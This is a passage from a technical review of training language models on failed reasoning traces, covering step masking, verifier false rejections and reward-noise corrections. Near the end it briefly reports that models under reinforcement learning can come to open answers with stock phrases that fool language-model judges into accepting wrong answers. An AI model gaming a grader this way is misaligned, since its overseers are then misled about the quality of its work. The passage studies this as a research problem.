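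Sampling noise is a more common problem. With 16 continuations from each of two adjacent points and a chance of success near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 0.18. Reliably detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 200 continuations from each point. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) reports that 16 continuations per point could resolve only 2.3% to 24.0% of the differences between adjacent steps, across three models. The paper describes a gate trained to reject bad steps as a model reasons. Labelling every low-value step as bad, including steps that had probably only inherited an earlier mistake, lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

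### Imitating solutions that end in a wrong answer

A model might learn something from imitating whole failed solutions if they contain many sound steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two sets of 19,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Both sets used the same problems, but one contained only traces that ended in right answers and the other only traces that ended in wrong ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

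| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Traces with right answers | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Imitating failures gave about three quarters as much improvement as imitating successes. But much of the improvement in both cases probably comes from distillation. DeepSeek-R1 is a far stronger model than the student, which can learn even from its failed traces how to break up a problem, check a result and try another approach. The experiment does not show that a model would gain from imitating its own failures.

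Once a student has learned this style, even training it on its own correct answers can make it worse. Yang and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems. Fine-tuning the model on its correct answers lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.5 points. All the methods that also used the wrong answers, including DPO and TOPR, did better than this.

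Their own method rewards the good parts of a failed solution:

1. A segmentation model splits the solution into steps.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a process reward model, which scores individual steps, each judge every step.
3. A step counts as right only if both judges approve it.
4. Training multiplies the usual negative weight on the step's tokens by a coefficient $\beta$ between −1 and 1.

If three quarters of a prompt's samples are right, each token of a wrong solution normally has a weight of −0.75. With $\beta = 0.5$, tokens in its good steps have a weight of −0.375. With $\beta = -0.5$, their weight is +0.375, so training makes those steps more likely even though the solution is wrong.

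The language-model judge marks a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach. The advantage, by contrast, does not penalize a step that merely continues from a mistake. Yang and colleagues report better results than the other methods on both AIME tests and on a coding benchmark, and found that requiring the two judges to agree worked better than using either alone.

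### Do wrong traces generalize better?

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, make the stronger claim that imitating wrong traces works better than imitating right ones on subjects outside the training data. They used Qwen3-8B to write solutions to mathematics problems and to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They discarded traces of more than 8,192 tokens and took equal numbers of right and wrong ones, 7,200 in all for mathematics and 17,400 for MMLU. They trained each student model for 20 epochs.

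The table gives average accuracy for students trained on the mathematics traces. The general tests are MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and BBH.

| Student | Math: right | Math: wrong | Math: both | General: right | General: wrong | General: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
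| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 22.2 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

Every student scored 10 to 15 points higher on the general tests when trained on wrong traces than when trained on right ones. Mixing right and wrong traces worked about as well as using wrong ones alone, so most of the benefit came from not filtering.

In the other direction, from MMLU to mathematics, the average advantage was only 2 points. The two largest students showed no advantage. In the two smallest, most of the advantage came from a 10-point lead on AMC 2023, or four of 40 problems.

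Tian and colleagues attribute the results to the greater variety of wrong solutions. They argue that right solutions resemble one another, so the student soon fits them and learns shortcuts, while wrong solutions fail in many ways and take longer to fit. The training loss did fall more slowly on wrong traces. The students trained on them also had 36% higher entropy while reasoning and used more words such as "wait" and "maybe".

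The checkpoints only partly support this explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU accuracy after training on right traces was 61.0% at both 5 and 20 epochs. With wrong traces, it rose from 62.6% to 73.1% over the same period. The gap widened because the student trained on wrong traces kept improving, not because the other student lost what it had learned.

Other differences between the two sets of traces could also matter. The numbers of right and wrong traces were balanced, but the traces apparently weren't matched by problem, so the wrong ones probably came from harder problems. When Yang and colleagues used the same problems for both sets, the right traces gave better results, though the study covered only mathematics.

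Some of the gain may also come from better answer formatting. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. A score that far below chance means the model rarely produced an answer the evaluation could read. Training that fixes the format raises accuracy without improving the reasoning.

Many of the traces marked wrong may have been right. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort them by type of error, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces (71%) under "Evaluation System". The label suggests a problem with the marking. If so, the experiment largely compared right answers that the checker recognized with right answers that it missed. Among the MMLU traces, this category made up 23%, and logical errors were the most common type.

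The training method GLOW keeps every trace and gives more weight to those whose loss fell least during the previous epoch. It raised the 7-billion-parameter student's general score from 65.6% to 67.3%, a much smaller gain than the 14 points from adding wrong traces.

### Masking the bad steps

A model can also be trained to imitate only the good steps of a failed attempt. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* for agents that fix software bugs. Each step consists of an action, such as editing a file, and the result the computer returns. Failed attempts are plentiful in this field. In their source dataset, 61% of the 25,000 attempts did not pass the tests.

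Their critic, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled each step of the failed attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then used the ordinary imitation loss with a weight of 0 on harmful steps and 1 on all others. The harmful step stays in the model's input, but the model doesn't learn to produce it. The model can still learn from the next step, which may repair the mistake and would make no sense without it.

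One study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts by a stronger model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed attempts | 28.5 |
| Successful and failed attempts | 28.5 |
| Successful attempts (RFT) | 30.9 |
| Successful attempts, and failed ones with masking | 32.2 |
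| Both kinds with masking | 29.4 |

Training on the failed attempts alone gave 90% of the improvement from RFT, which again suggests distillation from a stronger model. Masking added 1.3 points to RFT, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3, but that interval appears to reflect only the randomness in testing a finished model. Two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so the advantage over RFT could be due to chance. There is somewhat better evidence that masking makes failed attempts more useful. When training used only failed attempts, the rate was 28.5% over three runs without masking and 29.7% over two runs with it.

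The critic was weak. On 444 human-labelled steps, it identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. This may be why masking steps in the successful attempts as well made the result worse, since it removed useful steps from data that contained few mistakes.

Masking faulty actions in successful attempts seems to work when a more reliable signal identifies them. *SWE-Lego* (2026) masks actions that caused an error message, except for errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, and reports a gain of more than 2 points. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks badly formatted commands in successful attempts before reinforcement learning begins. Its 72-billion-parameter model went from 11% to 20% on SWE-bench Verified after this stage, though the paper does not separate the effect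 of masking from the effect of filtering the data.

### How many rejected samples are right?

Step labels cannot help if the checker is wrong about the final answer. Let $p$ be the true pass rate, $f_n$ the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and $f_p$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of right answers in the rejected pool is

$$\frac{p f_n}{p f_n + (1-p)(1-f_p)}$$

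The table shows the effect of a 10% error rate of one kind when the checker makes no errors of the other kind.

| True pass rate | Right answers among the rejected ($f_n = 0.1$) | Wrong answers among the accepted ($f_p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 0.5% |

Rejected samples are unreliable on easy prompts because few answers are actually wrong, so correct answers rejected by mistake can make up much of the rejected set. Accepted samples have the same problem on hard prompts, where few answers are right. GRPO makes both cases worse by giving the most weight to samples with the rarer outcome. If seven of the eight answers in a group pass, the failing answer gets a weight of −2.65, even though at a true pass rate of 0.95 it is more likely to be right than wrong.

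The same danger applies to choosing plausible rejected samples for preference pairs, because the more a rejected solution looks right, the more likely the checker wrongly rejected it.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a dataset of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem four times and marked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models both classified 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, as right. A manual review of 200 found one mistake.

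In *TinyV*, 38% of the rejected responses were right, although the abstract describes this as a share of all responses. There were about a million responses, four to each problem, so if the checker accepted nearly all the others, it rejected only about 10% of the right ones. At a pass rate of 0.86, that is enough to account for the 38%. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were answers containing ordinary words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

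Xu and colleagues then tracked these errors during GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems. Early in training, the checker marked all eight samples wrong for 50% of prompts, while the language models marked all eight wrong for only 35%. In the 15% of prompts that account for the difference, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once, but GRPO made no update because every reward was 0.

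Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviews the answers the rule-based checker rejects. It added 6% to the cost of training. The table gives final accuracy in percent. HardVerify-Math is a set of 250 problems chosen because their answers are hard to check.

| Model | Checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
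| Qwen2.5-7B | Rules and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rules and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The gains are large on the kinds of problems the checker misjudges and small or inconsistent elsewhere. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues selected ones where false rejections had occurred. A reviewer that sees only rejected answers can't remove false acceptances, and it adds more when it approves a wrong answer.

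### Why training often survives a bad checker

Even when two thirds of the rejected pool is right, training on fresh samples usually doesn't make a model worse, because the checker accepts most right answers and those updates outweigh the mistaken ones. For the prompt with $p = 0.95$ and $f_n = 0.1$, the observed pass rate is 0.855. With that as the baseline, a right answer has a weight of 0.145 when the checker accepts it and −0.855 when the checker rejects it. The average weight for a right answer is +0.045, while a wrong answer always has −0.855.

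Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, state the general rule. If the checker's errors don't depend on anything else about the answer, the average update with noisy rewards is

$$(1 - f_p - f_n)\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

A checker that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones therefore shortens the average update by 20% without changing its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same threshold using a different model of training. As long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, noise mainly affects how fast the model improves. Below that threshold, training makes the model worse. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, training switched from helping to hurting at the predicted point.

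A model can recover through repeated filtering. If its answers are right 5% of the time ($p = 0.05$) and the checker accepts every right answer and a random 10% of wrong ones, 34% of the accepted answers are right. A model that learns to reproduce those answers exactly will be right 34% of the time. If it samples and filters again, 84% of the accepted answers are right, and after a third round, 98% are.

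The recovery depends on the errors being random. If the checker accepts the same 10% of wrong answers every time, the first round still produces a model that is right 34% of the time. But the checker then accepts everything the model writes, so further rounds change nothing. Real checkers often make errors of this kind. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. During reinforcement learning, a model can start to use such a phrase more and more, which raises $f_p$.

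Training on fixed preference pairs is less protected against wrongly rejected answers than training on fresh samples. At $p = 0.8$ and $f_n = 0.1$, both answers are right in 29% of the pairs. Both answers were also right in the experiments where training on pairs of refusals made models refuse less.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$, which is 0 or 1, with

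$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_p}{1 - f_p - f_n}$$

With $f_p = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.2$, an accepted answer has a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, which makes the average reward correct. But GRPO's normalization would undo the correction, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same result for $\hat r$ as for $\tilde r$. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of GRPO's advantages.

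The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of $f_n$ and rejected answers a weight of $f_n - 1$. For a right answer, the two cases cancel on average:

$$(1-f_n)\,f_n + f_n\,(f_n-1) = 0$$

A wrong answer has an average weight of $-(1-f_p-f_n)$, and the average push comes entirely from wrong answers. With a perfect checker, this method trains on wrong answers alone. At $f_n = 0.09$, the weights are 0.09 for accepted answers and −0.91 for rejected ones. This is almost the same ratio as in Weighted-REINFORCE, though Zhu and colleagues chose theirs for a different reason. A small positive weight on accepted answers therefore also offsets the penalty on right answers that a checker rejects by mistake.

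Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under artificial and real checker errors, mostly in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They also report that the forward correction was more stable under heavy noise. To estimate $f_n$ during training, they send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model such as TinyV and count how many it accepts. They count every answer that passes the rule-based checker as right, so if that checker also accepts wrong answers, the estimate is least reliable on hard prompts.
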